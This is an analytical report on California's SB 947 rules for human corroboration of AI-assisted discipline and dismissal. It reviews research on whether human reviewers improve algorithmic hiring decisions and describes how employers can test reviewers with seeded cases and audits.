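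The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers any process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially affects people. An employer must not rely *solely* on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies *primarily* on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. Neither rule covers hiring or promotion. An earlier version would also have banned employers from predicting workers' behaviour to make decisions about them, including decisions on promotion, which could have ruled out many ratings of potential. The Assembly removed that ban in August.

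The law defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". When SB 7 used the same words, the law firm Fisher Phillips noted that there was no clear guidance on where one ends and the other begins. If software blocks a worker's pass and stops their pay without anyone deciding to, the employer has plainly relied solely on the software. At the other extreme, if a manager follows up a flag by interviewing three witnesses and dismisses the worker because of what they said, the employer could argue that the flag was only a lead, and that it did not have to corroborate the flag or notify the worker. Many disputes will probably fall between these cases, with a manager who read the flag, glanced at the file and signed off on the decision.

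### Can a system corroborate itself?

The reviewer's task changed a good deal as the bill went through the legislature. Mintz (2025), a law firm, quotes what SB 7 would have required. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) gives the March version of that bill, and the Assembly committee described the June version.

| Version | When an employer needed a human reviewer | What the reviewer had to do |
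|---|---|---|
| SB 7, vetoed in October 2025 | It relied primarily on the output | Review the output, and compile and review any other relevant information |
| SB 947, March 2026 | The output assisted the decision | Conduct an independent investigation and compile supporting information |
| SB 947, June 2026 | It relied primarily on the output | Conduct an independent investigation and compile supporting information |
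| SB 947 as signed | It relies primarily on the output | Corroborate the decision with the data behind the output, or with other supporting information |

CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) correctly reads the final bill as allowing a reviewer to corroborate a decision with the system's own data. The Assembly amended the bill on 21 August, nine days before passing it, according to the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026). The amendment struck out the "independent investigation" and let the reviewer use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS stands for automated decision system) or other supporting information, so the employer can choose which to use.

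The law lists evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews only as examples of what supporting information may include. CDF Labor Law suggests that a manager will have to review them, which is good advice but overstates the duty.

Publicity from Senator Jerry McNerney's office reflects the change. In February, the office promised "independent verification" in *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*. After the final vote, it promised only "verification" in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*.

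Suppose a warehouse worker makes no scans between 14:10 and 14:57, and the software flags 47 minutes of idle time. The reviewer opens the scan log and finds no scans in that period, so the employer can claim to have corroborated the flag. In fact, the worker spent those 47 minutes training a new colleague, as she would have explained if anyone had asked. An independent investigation would very likely have involved asking her or her supervisor.

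A reviewer who checks the system's data might still discover that the scans belonged to someone else, or that the software had ignored a lunch break. But, as with the payroll applicant, checking the data cannot reveal what it left out.

The law expressly allows the system's data to be used as corroboration, and legislators deliberately removed the word "independent". A worker could still argue that repeating a claim does not corroborate it, since "corroborate" normally implies support from another source. A court might have some sympathy, but the argument looks weak given the law's wording and the legislators' change.

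The amendment also narrows the gap between what the law forbids and what it permits. An employer that dismisses the warehouse worker because of the flag alone has relied solely on the system. If a manager first spends two minutes confirming that the log matches the flag, the employer can say that it relied primarily on the system and had a human corroborate the result, even though the evidence against her is the same.

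If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it to discipline or dismiss the worker. It may still act on other evidence. "Incomplete" is probably the most useful of these grounds. A reviewer who learns about the training session should conclude that the flag is incomplete, and the employer must then drop it. But the law does not require the reviewer to look for the training session, and it sets no standard for the reviewer's training, authority or time.

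Many larger businesses will have to do more than SB 947 requires, because the bill leaves the state's privacy regulations in force. Those regulations count a human as involved only if that person analyses the output along with any other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who checks a flag only against the log that produced it could satisfy SB 947 but not count as involved under the privacy regulations.

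### The arguments over SB 947

Unions argued that software lets employers manage people faster, on a larger scale and more secretly than was possible before. They pointed to Amazon warehouses, where they said speed quotas had forced workers to skip bathroom breaks. They believed human oversight would prevent mistakes and abuse while leaving employers free to use the tools. When Newsom signed the bill, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) described it as a ban on using AI to fire or discipline workers without human oversight and corroborating data. That description is accurate, subject to a qualification about where the data may come from.

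McNerney gave legislators three examples of harm. Nurses who found shifts through an app received unequal pay set by an algorithm, Uber Eats suspended a courier after a failed face check, and a software developer lost his job because of a computer error. The final law covers hardly any of these cases. The Assembly removed the bill's rules on pay and its coverage of independent contractors and account deactivations, so the law would not help a courier in Manjang's position.

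The developer, Ibrahim Diallo, lost his job because his manager had been laid off without renewing Diallo's contract in a new computer system, according to the Senate labour committee. The system cancelled Diallo's pass, then his access to every program he used, and security staff escorted him out of the building. He needed a manager with the power to stop the process, but his new manager could do nothing, and the company took three weeks to work out what had happened. Diallo got his job back but was not paid for those three weeks. SB 947 probably would not have applied, since the system seems to have carried out a routine instruction and not scored or recommended anything.

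A coalition of employers led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that the bill would raise costs, lead to expensive litigation over any misstep, and discourage tools that can reduce bias. Its more specific objections to the early versions were stronger. The March text treated a system that contributed 1% to a decision the same as one that contributed 99%. It would also have given workers the evidence their employer had gathered against them, which might include confidential statements by colleagues. Cities and counties added that their union contracts already let staff appeal.

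Legislators met most of these objections. They replaced "assist" with "primarily", dropped workers' right to sue, and gave workers access to only a description of their own data, instead of a copy of the data and supporting evidence. The Chamber opposed the bill to the end. If each review takes an hour, a firm that dismisses ten people a year based on a software flag would spend about ten hours a year on reviews under the final version, plus time on the notices. The amendments that met employers' concerns about cost and confidentiality were mostly reasonable. Dropping the independent investigation is harder to defend, because it was the part most likely to catch a mistake.

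### Notice, proof and penalties

An employer that relied primarily on a system must give the worker a separate written notice, in plain language, when it announces the decision. The notice must tell the worker:

- that the employer relied primarily on an automated system;
- that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output;
- whom to contact for more information and for a description of the worker's data;
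- that the employer may not retaliate against the worker for using these rights.

The notice does not have to include what the reviewer looked at. The warehouse worker would learn that a human had corroborated her idle time. She would have to ask which data the system had used before she could explain about the training session, and by then she would already have lost her job.

California's Labor Commissioner, who mainly enforces the state's wage laws, can investigate complaints and issue citations, and public prosecutors can bring cases. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. In court they can also seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees, and CDF Labor Law expects reinstatement to be a possible remedy. A union contract can waive the law if the waiver is clear and the contract protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

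Once a worker has shown that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer without a record of the review would have much the same difficulty as Uber had in Amsterdam. An apparent drafting error may weaken this protection. The clause applies to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", but legislators removed deactivations from the rest of the bill and presumably meant to write "termination". An employer might therefore argue that the burden of proof does not shift when it dismisses someone.

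The commissioner's office may investigate only a small share of complaints. It expected as many as 4,000 a year under the July version, which still covered contractors, and estimated that investigating 285 more cases a year would cost about $5.1 million, or nearly $18,000 each. If it investigated only 285 of 4,000 complaints, each complaint would have about a 7% chance of being investigated. A $500 penalty would then cost the employer an average of about $36 per complaint, less than many HR managers are paid for an hour's work. The narrower final law should produce fewer complaints, and employers may worry more about punitive damages than about the penalty.

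SB 947 may not protect a reviewer who refuses to corroborate a flag. It forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights under it or help to enforce it. The reviewer could argue that refusing counts as helping to enforce the law, but the text does not mention reviewers. The EU's Platform Work Directive protects them explicitly. A manager who wants the dismissal to go ahead could also give the file to someone more likely to corroborate the flag, since SB 947 requires only "a human".

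## Does letting people overrule the AI improve decisions?

A reviewer who can overrule the software will correct some of its mistakes and wrongly reject some of its correct recommendations. Whether decisions improve on average depends on which happens more often. For a yes-or-no decision, arithmetic gives the break-even point. The evidence on whether real reviewers reach it is mixed, and most of it suggests that they do worse than the laws described earlier assume.

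### The break-even point

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the reviewer's hit rate and *f* the false-override rate. The software is right in a share 1 − *e* of cases, and the reviewer leaves a share 1 − *f* of those alone. It is wrong in a share *e*, and the reviewer overrules a share *h* of those. With only two possible answers, overruling a wrong one always produces the right one, so:

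accuracy after review = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e* × *h*

Without review, accuracy would be 1 − *e*. Review therefore helps only if *e* × *h* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches half of those errors, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer overrides fewer than about 5.6% of the correct recommendations. At that rate, a reviewer of 1,000 files would correct 50 mistakes and make 50 new ones.

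The limit becomes much stricter as the software improves. The table assumes that the reviewer always catches half the errors.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors caught in 10,000 files | False-override rate must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,500 | 21.4% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 500 | 5.6% |
| 5% | 250 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.05% |

Reviewers may not keep catching half of the errors, since recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study put in less effort when they had a better AI. If reviewers caught only 20% of the errors made by software that is wrong 1% of the time, the limit would drop from 0.5% to 0.2%.

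Review improves decisions only if more than half of all overrides are right. A reviewer should therefore overrule the software only when it is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. This requires reviewers to judge their own reliability, which people often do badly. In Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's experiment, reviewers overruled 45% of wrong recommendations and 30% of correct ones. At those rates, review would help only if the software was wrong more than 40% of the time, and few employers would knowingly buy such a tool.

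A smaller share of overrides needs to be right when the mistake they prevent is worse than the one they risk. If an employer thinks losing a good applicant is five times as bad as holding an unnecessary interview, overruling rejections is worthwhile when more than one in six of those overrides is right.

### Managers who overruled a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015; journal version 2018), the largest workplace study of people overruling an algorithm, examined 15 firms that hired for the same low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. In a fairly simple hiring test, applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality and reasoning, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged HR managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred.

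New employees stayed about 25% longer after a location introduced the test. This mattered to the firms because half of their workers left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then studied about 91,000 people hired by 445 managers after testing began. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or hired a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. They divided this count by the most exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants, because a manager with no green applicants cannot pass one over. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions.

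Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate, roughly ten percentage points, went with 6% to 7% less time in the job. This held when the researchers compared managers at the same location with similar pools of applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer.

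Some green applicants whom a manager passed over one month got a job there in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. They stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them and about 4% longer than the yellow ones, though the 4% difference could be chance. Exceptions also brought no measurable gain in hourly output among the quarter of hires for whom the researchers could see it, so there was no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers.

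The study did not randomly assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions. The researchers also could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had overruled the test. But the pattern held where there were at least as many green applicants as vacancies, which makes declined offers a less likely explanation.

The study compares managers who often overruled the test with those who did so less often. It is good evidence against frequent overruling, but it does not show that a firm should forbid overruling altogether, because a few well-founded exceptions might be better than none. The jobs were also simple, and the HR managers generally did not supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues expect managers' own knowledge to be more useful in skilled work, and cite research that found discretion over performance management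 valuable in a high-skilled profession. A manager considering a promotion may therefore have more to add than these HR managers did.

### When people and AI decide together

Experiments outside hiring help explain when a person's judgement adds something. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a workplace reviewer does.

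People with an AI did better than people without one, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding an AI could therefore improve the decisions of an employer that used to rely on recruiters, even if the AI would have made better decisions without the recruiters.

The average hides a large difference between two situations. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Two tasks from a single research team show the contrast:

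| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. In the hotel task, participants would have done better if they had always agreed with the AI. This is awkward for employers, who often buy software because they expect it to judge better than their staff. As AI improves, more tasks will presumably resemble the hotel task. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, although vendors often offer them as aids to review.

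The results varied enormously between experiments, and later work gives some reason to think that the average understates how well people can do with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same 74 papers and found that researchers had told participants the correct answer after each case in only 10 of them. The typical experiment had about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, so participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

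With such feedback, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone, and without it slightly worse, though neither result was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice. Combining explanations with feedback was associated with a gain of 0.30 standard deviations, though the estimate was imprecise, while giving explanations without feedback was associated with a loss of 0.31. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the experiments may explain the gap. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that make this comparison directly.

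If reviewers need feedback to learn, recruiters will find learning difficult because they get almost none on the people they reject. An employer could provide some by mixing in test cases with known answers and telling reviewers those answers afterwards.

### Recruiters and an AI score the same interviews

Recruiters may resemble the people classifying birds or those reading hotel reviews, depending on whether they judge applicants better than the software does. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Monash University, compared recruiters and software directly. The researchers advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and collected 1,019 recorded interviews. A widely used commercial AI scored the transcripts. Four professional recruiters watched or listened to the same interviews and scored them by the same criteria, without knowing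 about the AI. About a year after the candidates applied, the researchers looked them up on LinkedIn and found roughly 80%.

Candidates whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were seven percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with four points for the recruiters' score. When the researchers put both scores into one model, the AI's score kept nearly all its predictive value, while the recruiters' score added less than one point, which could easily be chance. Among people who had been unemployed, a higher AI score was associated with an eight-point higher chance of finding work, compared with one point for a higher recruiter score.

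The recruiters' scores for later answers closely followed their score for the first answer, and nearly half of all their marks fell between 3 and 4 out of 5. Their scores also became less predictive as the day went on. Men made up 48% of the AI's top quarter of candidates and 63% of the recruiters', so in this case overruling the AI with the recruiters' ranking would have made the shortlist less gender-balanced.

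The AI had learned from more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three human experts. Part of its advantage may therefore come from averaging many people's judgement, which reduces the effect of any one recruiter's lapses.

Finding any new job within a year is a rough sign of a candidate's quality, and it does not show who would have done well in the jobs advertised. Even the AI's score explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role. The recruiters never saw the AI's scores, so the experiment compares their judgments of an interview with the AI's rather than testing whether overruling the AI helps. It also does not test reviewers who use information from outside the interview, for example by telephoning a referee or learning about an illness.

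Pooling independent opinions has worked well in medicine. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different errors that cancelled out. Pooling gives no one the last word, so a single overconfident doctor cannot overrule a correct result.

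The same approach would have helped little with Avery and colleagues' recruiters. They scored the same interviews as the AI, and adding their scores to the AI's left the explained variation at about 2%, whereas adding an automated score of each candidate's CV raised it to about 3%. As in the payroll applicant's case, a reviewer is most likely to improve on the software by finding information it did not have.

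### Recruiters who made the shortlist fairer

The best evidence in favour of human involvement comes from Jobindex, the Danish job portal where recruiters may check an AI's list of candidates or skip it. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. The recruiters checked the list for 37,070 of these jobs and then usually searched for more candidates themselves. For the other 21,695, they used only their own search.

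The study measures gender balance with a parity ratio, which is the share of available women who made a list divided by the share of available men who did. A ratio of 1 means women and men had the same chance of making the list. If recruiters contact 100 of every 10,000 men in the database and the ratio is 0.85, they contact 85 of every 10,000 women.

| Candidates | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, if recruiters had simply contacted those people | 0.699 |
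| Contacted after a manual search only | 0.813 |
| Contacted when recruiters checked the list and then searched | 0.854 |
| Of these, found on the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Of these, found in the later search | 0.876 |

Women were at a disadvantage throughout, but least when recruiters used both methods. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is "more than the sum of its parts", perhaps because seeing the AI's suggestions influences the search that follows, though they cannot say how. The search results hide candidates' names, photographs and gender, so it is unclear how recruiters could have balanced their lists on purpose.

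The recruiters' freedom to choose when to check the list weakens this conclusion. They often decided by how hard a job seemed to fill and which industry it was in. The ratio compares the people contacted with everyone on the database, not just those qualified for the job, so a vacancy for an electrician will produce a low ratio whatever the recruiter does. Imagine that recruiters always reach 0.9 for office jobs and 0.6 for manual trades, with or without the AI. If trades made up 15% of the jobs where they checked the list and 29% of those where they skipped it, simple averages would come to about 0.855 and 0.813. That would reproduce the gap between the two groups even if the AI's list had no effect at all. (The paper's text also gives this gap as 0.063, although the averages it reports differ by only 0.041.)

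A comparison within the same jobs avoids this problem. Where recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.710 among its top candidates and 0.854 among the people the recruiters contacted. The evidence is therefore fairly good that recruiters reduced the AI's imbalance, but much weaker that the AI improved on what recruiters would have done without it. The ratio also rose at each stage, from the candidates recruiters saw to those whose CVs they opened to those they contacted, which suggests that closer attention helped.

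A more balanced list may not be more accurate, and Jobindex does not learn who gets hired. But candidates on more balanced lists were no less likely to respond positively when a recruiter contacted them, so there is no sign that they were worse matches. People's changes do not always increase balance, however. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment sometimes overrode a fair AI to suit their own preferences.

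### Can a reviewer make bad software acceptable?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green argues that laws rely on reviewers for oversight they mostly cannot provide. He compared 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people use such tools. He concludes that people usually override algorithms in the wrong cases, and that explanations and training do not reliably fix this.

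Some of Green's evidence comes from American courts, where judges often overrule risk scores that support releasing a defendant before trial. Judges have also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is the more damaging finding. A judge who detains more people than the score suggests may be considering something the score leaves out, but that can hardly justify treating people with equal scores differently by race. Green's conclusion has exceptions. He cites one from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff using a child-protection tool overrode many of its errors.

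Green's larger worry is that a rule requiring oversight makes a bad tool look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences. An employer is in the same position if it buys software to make hiring more accurate and then tells rejected applicants that the software only supports a human decision.

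Green also thinks a need for frequent overrides is a reason to distrust the tool. If an agency would not use an algorithm without people regularly correcting it, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Some tools would be objectionable even if reviewers corrected every error. Workers would still have good reason to object to a system that times their toilet breaks, for example.

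Under Green's proposed alternative, outlined earlier, the agency would use its written justification first to rule out uses that no degree of accuracy could make acceptable, and then to assess how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If this approach were applied to employment, software could mostly handle a check for a required licence, provided it did so reliably. People alone would decide whether to dismiss someone for misconduct if the only software available was unreliable. In intermediate cases, such as promotions for which a reliable rating is available, people would decide by default, and the agency would add the software only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

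That research would start with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public and then involve the staff who would use the tool. In the second stage, the agency would publish its case and the evidence, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. Afterwards, the agency would keep monitoring overrides for problems such as racial disparities.

This order is better than buying a tool and then looking for someone to supervise it. It is harder for private employers to follow, because they have no electorate to approve their plans. A works council could approve them on behalf of existing staff, but not applicants. A small firm could not run its own experiments, but it could ask the vendor for results from people doing similar work and treat a refusal as a reason not to buy.

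### Reasons that do not depend on the average

Even if review didn't improve average accuracy, an employer might still owe it to people. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who talks to a student with poor marks and learns that the student is caring for siblings at home. A grading system could record every mark correctly and still treat the student unfairly by applying the same standard to someone in very different circumstances. A worker facing dismissal has a similar claim to a hearing. Most people would want the chance to explain themselves before losing their job, even if they knew explanations seldom changed the result.

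In Avery and colleagues' experiment, 85% of applicants who faced no interview confirmed that they were still interested, 68% of those given a live online interview attended it, and 40% of those given a recorded interview completed it. Telling applicants that an AI rather than a person would assess the recording changed the completion rate by only three percentage points, which could be chance. Applicants may have minded having nobody to talk to more than being scored by a machine, though the live group contained only 94 people.

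A second reason is to catch **unusual cases**, which barely affect average accuracy. Suppose software is wrong about 100 of 10,000 applicants. A reviewer overrules it only after finding a relevant fact that it lacked, and so corrects 20 of those errors and makes two new ones. Accuracy rises from 99% to 99.18%. An evaluation might well miss that change, but 20 people get a fair decision they would otherwise have been denied. Although the hit rate is only 20%, this reviewer is well above the break-even point because the false-override rate is about 0.02%. A reviewer who overruled the software whenever its score felt wrong would probably catch more errors but could easily do more harm.

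The third is **answerability**. People who lose a job or a promotion can reasonably expect someone to explain the decision and take responsibility for it, even when it is right. Software cannot be held liable, which Corrêa and colleagues see as one of the main reasons for requiring human oversight. But the wrong person may be held responsible, as in Elish's moral crumple zones. Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match. The technology's suppliers and the chief of police all blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A reviewer can fairly answer for how they handled one file, but the managers who chose the software should answer for its quality.

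None of these reasons supports rubber-stamping, because a reviewer who never opens the file can't consider anyone's case or explain the decision. They also don't require letting reviewers overrule the software whenever they disagree with it. An employer could ask reviewers to overrule it when they have new evidence or when a recommendation conflicts with written policy, and to report other disagreements to whoever maintains the tool. If reviewers keep overruling the payroll software because it penalises career gaps, the employer should remove the penalty. Otherwise the next applicant with a 14-month gap will still depend on the reviewer reading the covering letter.

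## How can an employer test whether its review works?

An employer that has to defend its review will probably start with the override rate, because its software already logs overrides. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 files, and 100 of the recommendations are wrong. The first reviewer overrules 50 of the wrong recommendations and none of the correct ones. The second overrules 50 recommendations at random. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the first corrects 50 errors and the second corrects about 5.

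| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 50 | 5 |
| Correct recommendations overruled | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 50 | 140 |

The log shows 50 overrides for each reviewer, but the second reviewer produced worse results than the software would have alone. An employer can learn little from the override rate by itself unless it is zero over many files. Wagner and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, both treat a zero rate as a sign that the review is not real.

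### Seeded cases

Fingerprint examiners, like recruiters who reject applicants, rarely find out whether they were right. According to a forensic science document from the US Department of Justice, only samples of known origin can give them reliable feedback.

Airports have used seeded cases on a very large scale. Their X-ray machines project images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer reacts. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 officers at one European airport. Officers who spotted more of them also did better in tests where the airport sent people through with real prohibited items. An officer whose hit rate on the projected images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing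 one of these tests. But officers found a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones, so seeded cases are likely to overstate somewhat the share of real errors that an employer's reviewers catch.

For the payroll job, an employer could build its seeded cases like this:

1. Decide which errors to plant, such as a contract the software missed, a foreign qualification it did not recognise, or a career gap that the covering letter explains.
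2. Invent applicants, or take closed files and change the names and other identifying details. Run the files through the software if possible. If someone just types in a low score, the points won't add up, and the reviewer may notice the test instead of the error.
3. Ask two experienced people who cannot see the score to decide each case, and drop any file on which they disagree.
4. Add clean cases, in which the same two people agree with the software. Without these, a reviewer who overruled everything would get full marks.
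5. Mix the files in at a low rate, and make sure that someone answers the phone number on each CV, because a good reviewer may ring it.
6. Remove the files before an invented applicant takes a real person's interview slot.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that a test that uses planted errors measures only the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

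Fake files are hard to make convincing. The Houston Forensic Science Center sends its analysts fake cases packaged like police evidence. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 861 of these cases between 2015 and 2018 and recognised 51 of them, or 6%. They noticed handwriting too neat for a police officer, and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would hold it. Recruiters who read hundreds of CVs would probably notice if several shared the same phrasing.

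The analysts completed every case satisfactorily, so the programme cannot show how reliably disguised tests expose poor work. It did reveal weak procedures. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting a fingerprint test, so the laboratory added a third check. The laboratory aims to make fake cases 5% of its workload and thinks a programme like this needs at least two full-time staff. Fake CVs take less work to make than fake blood samples. If each CV took an hour, one person could make 50 in less than two weeks.

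### What 30 out of 50 means

Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, a hit rate of 60%. Chance can strongly affect the result of such a small test, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. The employer can conclude that its reviewers miss many errors, but not whether they catch slightly under half or nearly three-quarters. Catching 34 in the next test would not be convincing evidence of improvement.

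| Seeded errors caught | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% |

A small employer with ten test cases learns most from an extreme result. Catching six of the ten errors is compatible with almost any quality of review, but catching none means that review is failing. Even five cases can reveal a problem, since a reviewer who normally catches 60% of errors would miss all five only about once in 100 tests. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency tests to calibrating an instrument. Failing invalidates any claim to accuracy, but passing does not guarantee accurate measurements in the field.

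A small employer can also ask the reviewer to talk through each miss. Someone who never opened the covering letter needs different help from someone who read it but assumed the software's recommendation was right. Ten cases a quarter would add up to 50 in 15 months, although the total means little if the software or the reviewers change during that time.

The employer needs clean cases in even larger numbers. If the software is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, review reduces mistakes only when the false-override rate is below about 6.7%, by the condition in the previous section. Reviewers who overrule two of 50 clean cases have a rate of 4%, but the interval runs from 1% to 13%, so the employer can't tell whether review reduces mistakes. With 16 out of 400, the interval narrows to between 2.5% and 6.4%, which is below the threshold. Clean cases are easy to find,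 because most ordinary files can be used once two people have confirmed the recommendation.

These numbers are too small for judging individuals. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 projected images per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. Testing experts recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences, and that took 214 images on average. An employer that disciplined a recruiter for catching 30 out of 50 might well be punishing them for bad luck.

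Gan and Gan also recommend testing the same people with and without the automated aid, which helps to explain a poor result. If recruiters catch 60% of errors when they can see the score and 85% when they can't, seeing the score is making them miss errors, and the employer should hide it until they have formed a view. If they catch 60% either way, they more likely lack information, time or skill.

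Repeating the unaided test would show whether reviewers are losing the ability to judge applications themselves. Gan and Gan cite a medical study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study was observational, so the drop may be due to a change in the patients or the doctors' effort rather than a loss of skill.

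### Reviewers who expect a test

If reviewers know about the tests, they may read more carefully than usual and make the review look better than it is. Hundl and colleagues describe a 1977 study in which American forensic laboratories made more mistakes on disguised samples than on samples they knew to be tests. *Blind testing in firearms* also reports that analysts may behave differently during a declared test. Yet most forensic laboratories still use only declared tests, according to *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories*.

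This is a good argument against announcing a test day, but a weaker one against seeded cases. An employer can tell reviewers that tests happen without telling them when or in which files. If reviewers read every file carefully because any file might be a test, real applicants benefit. Airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans partly for this reason. The tests have to continue, however, because a result from the first month may be a poor guide to how reviewers perform in the second year. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later returned to their earlier practice.

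The Houston laboratory gives a coffee-shop gift card to analysts who correctly identify a test and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. In hiring, a wrong guess could seriously harm an applicant, because a real person with an unusual career may look invented. Reviewers should therefore decide a file they suspect is a test as they would any other, and report their suspicion afterwards.

Employers should also delay feedback on test cases. Airport machines tell officers immediately whether an item was a projected test image, and Buser and colleagues warn that officers may then wrongly assume that any other bag is safe. UK government guidance for forensic laboratories recommends sharing results with all staff, ideally to help them learn and not just as a management tool. That seems right for recruiters too, because they will otherwise put their effort into spotting tests.

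### Checks on real files

Real files can contain faults that nobody thought to plant, but there is no list of correct answers to check them against. An employer can instead give a random sample of decided files to a second reviewer, without the score or the first reviewer's decision. When the Houston laboratory did this with firearms evidence, the two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of 40 checks, then discussed and settled all eight. Recruiters will presumably disagree about CVs more often than examiners do about firearms evidence, so disagreement alone does not prove that the first reviewer was careless.

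A more informative test compares how often reviewers agree with the software when they see its output and when they don't. Suppose reviewers who see the output agree with it in 96% of files, and colleagues who don't see it agree in only 80% of the same files. The output is probably swaying the first group, for better or worse. A third person would have to read the disputed files to find out which.

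Employers also need to audit approvals. The careful reviewer at the start of this section approved 950 recommendations, including all 50 remaining errors. A random sample of 100 approvals would contain about five of those errors. An auditor can check whether the reviewer opened the application and whether the stated reason mentions anything in it.

The auditor should follow each override to its final outcome. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of control, and suggests checking whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. If a reviewer overrides the AI's rejection of 50 applicants and hiring managers then reject 45 of them without an interview, the reviewer has little real power over the outcome.

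Time logs are easy to check, but averages can mislead. A three-minute average may mean that the reviewer spent nearly six minutes on half of the files and a few seconds on the rest. The employer should look at the spread of review times, separately for rejections and interviews, and compare those times with how long it takes to read a file.

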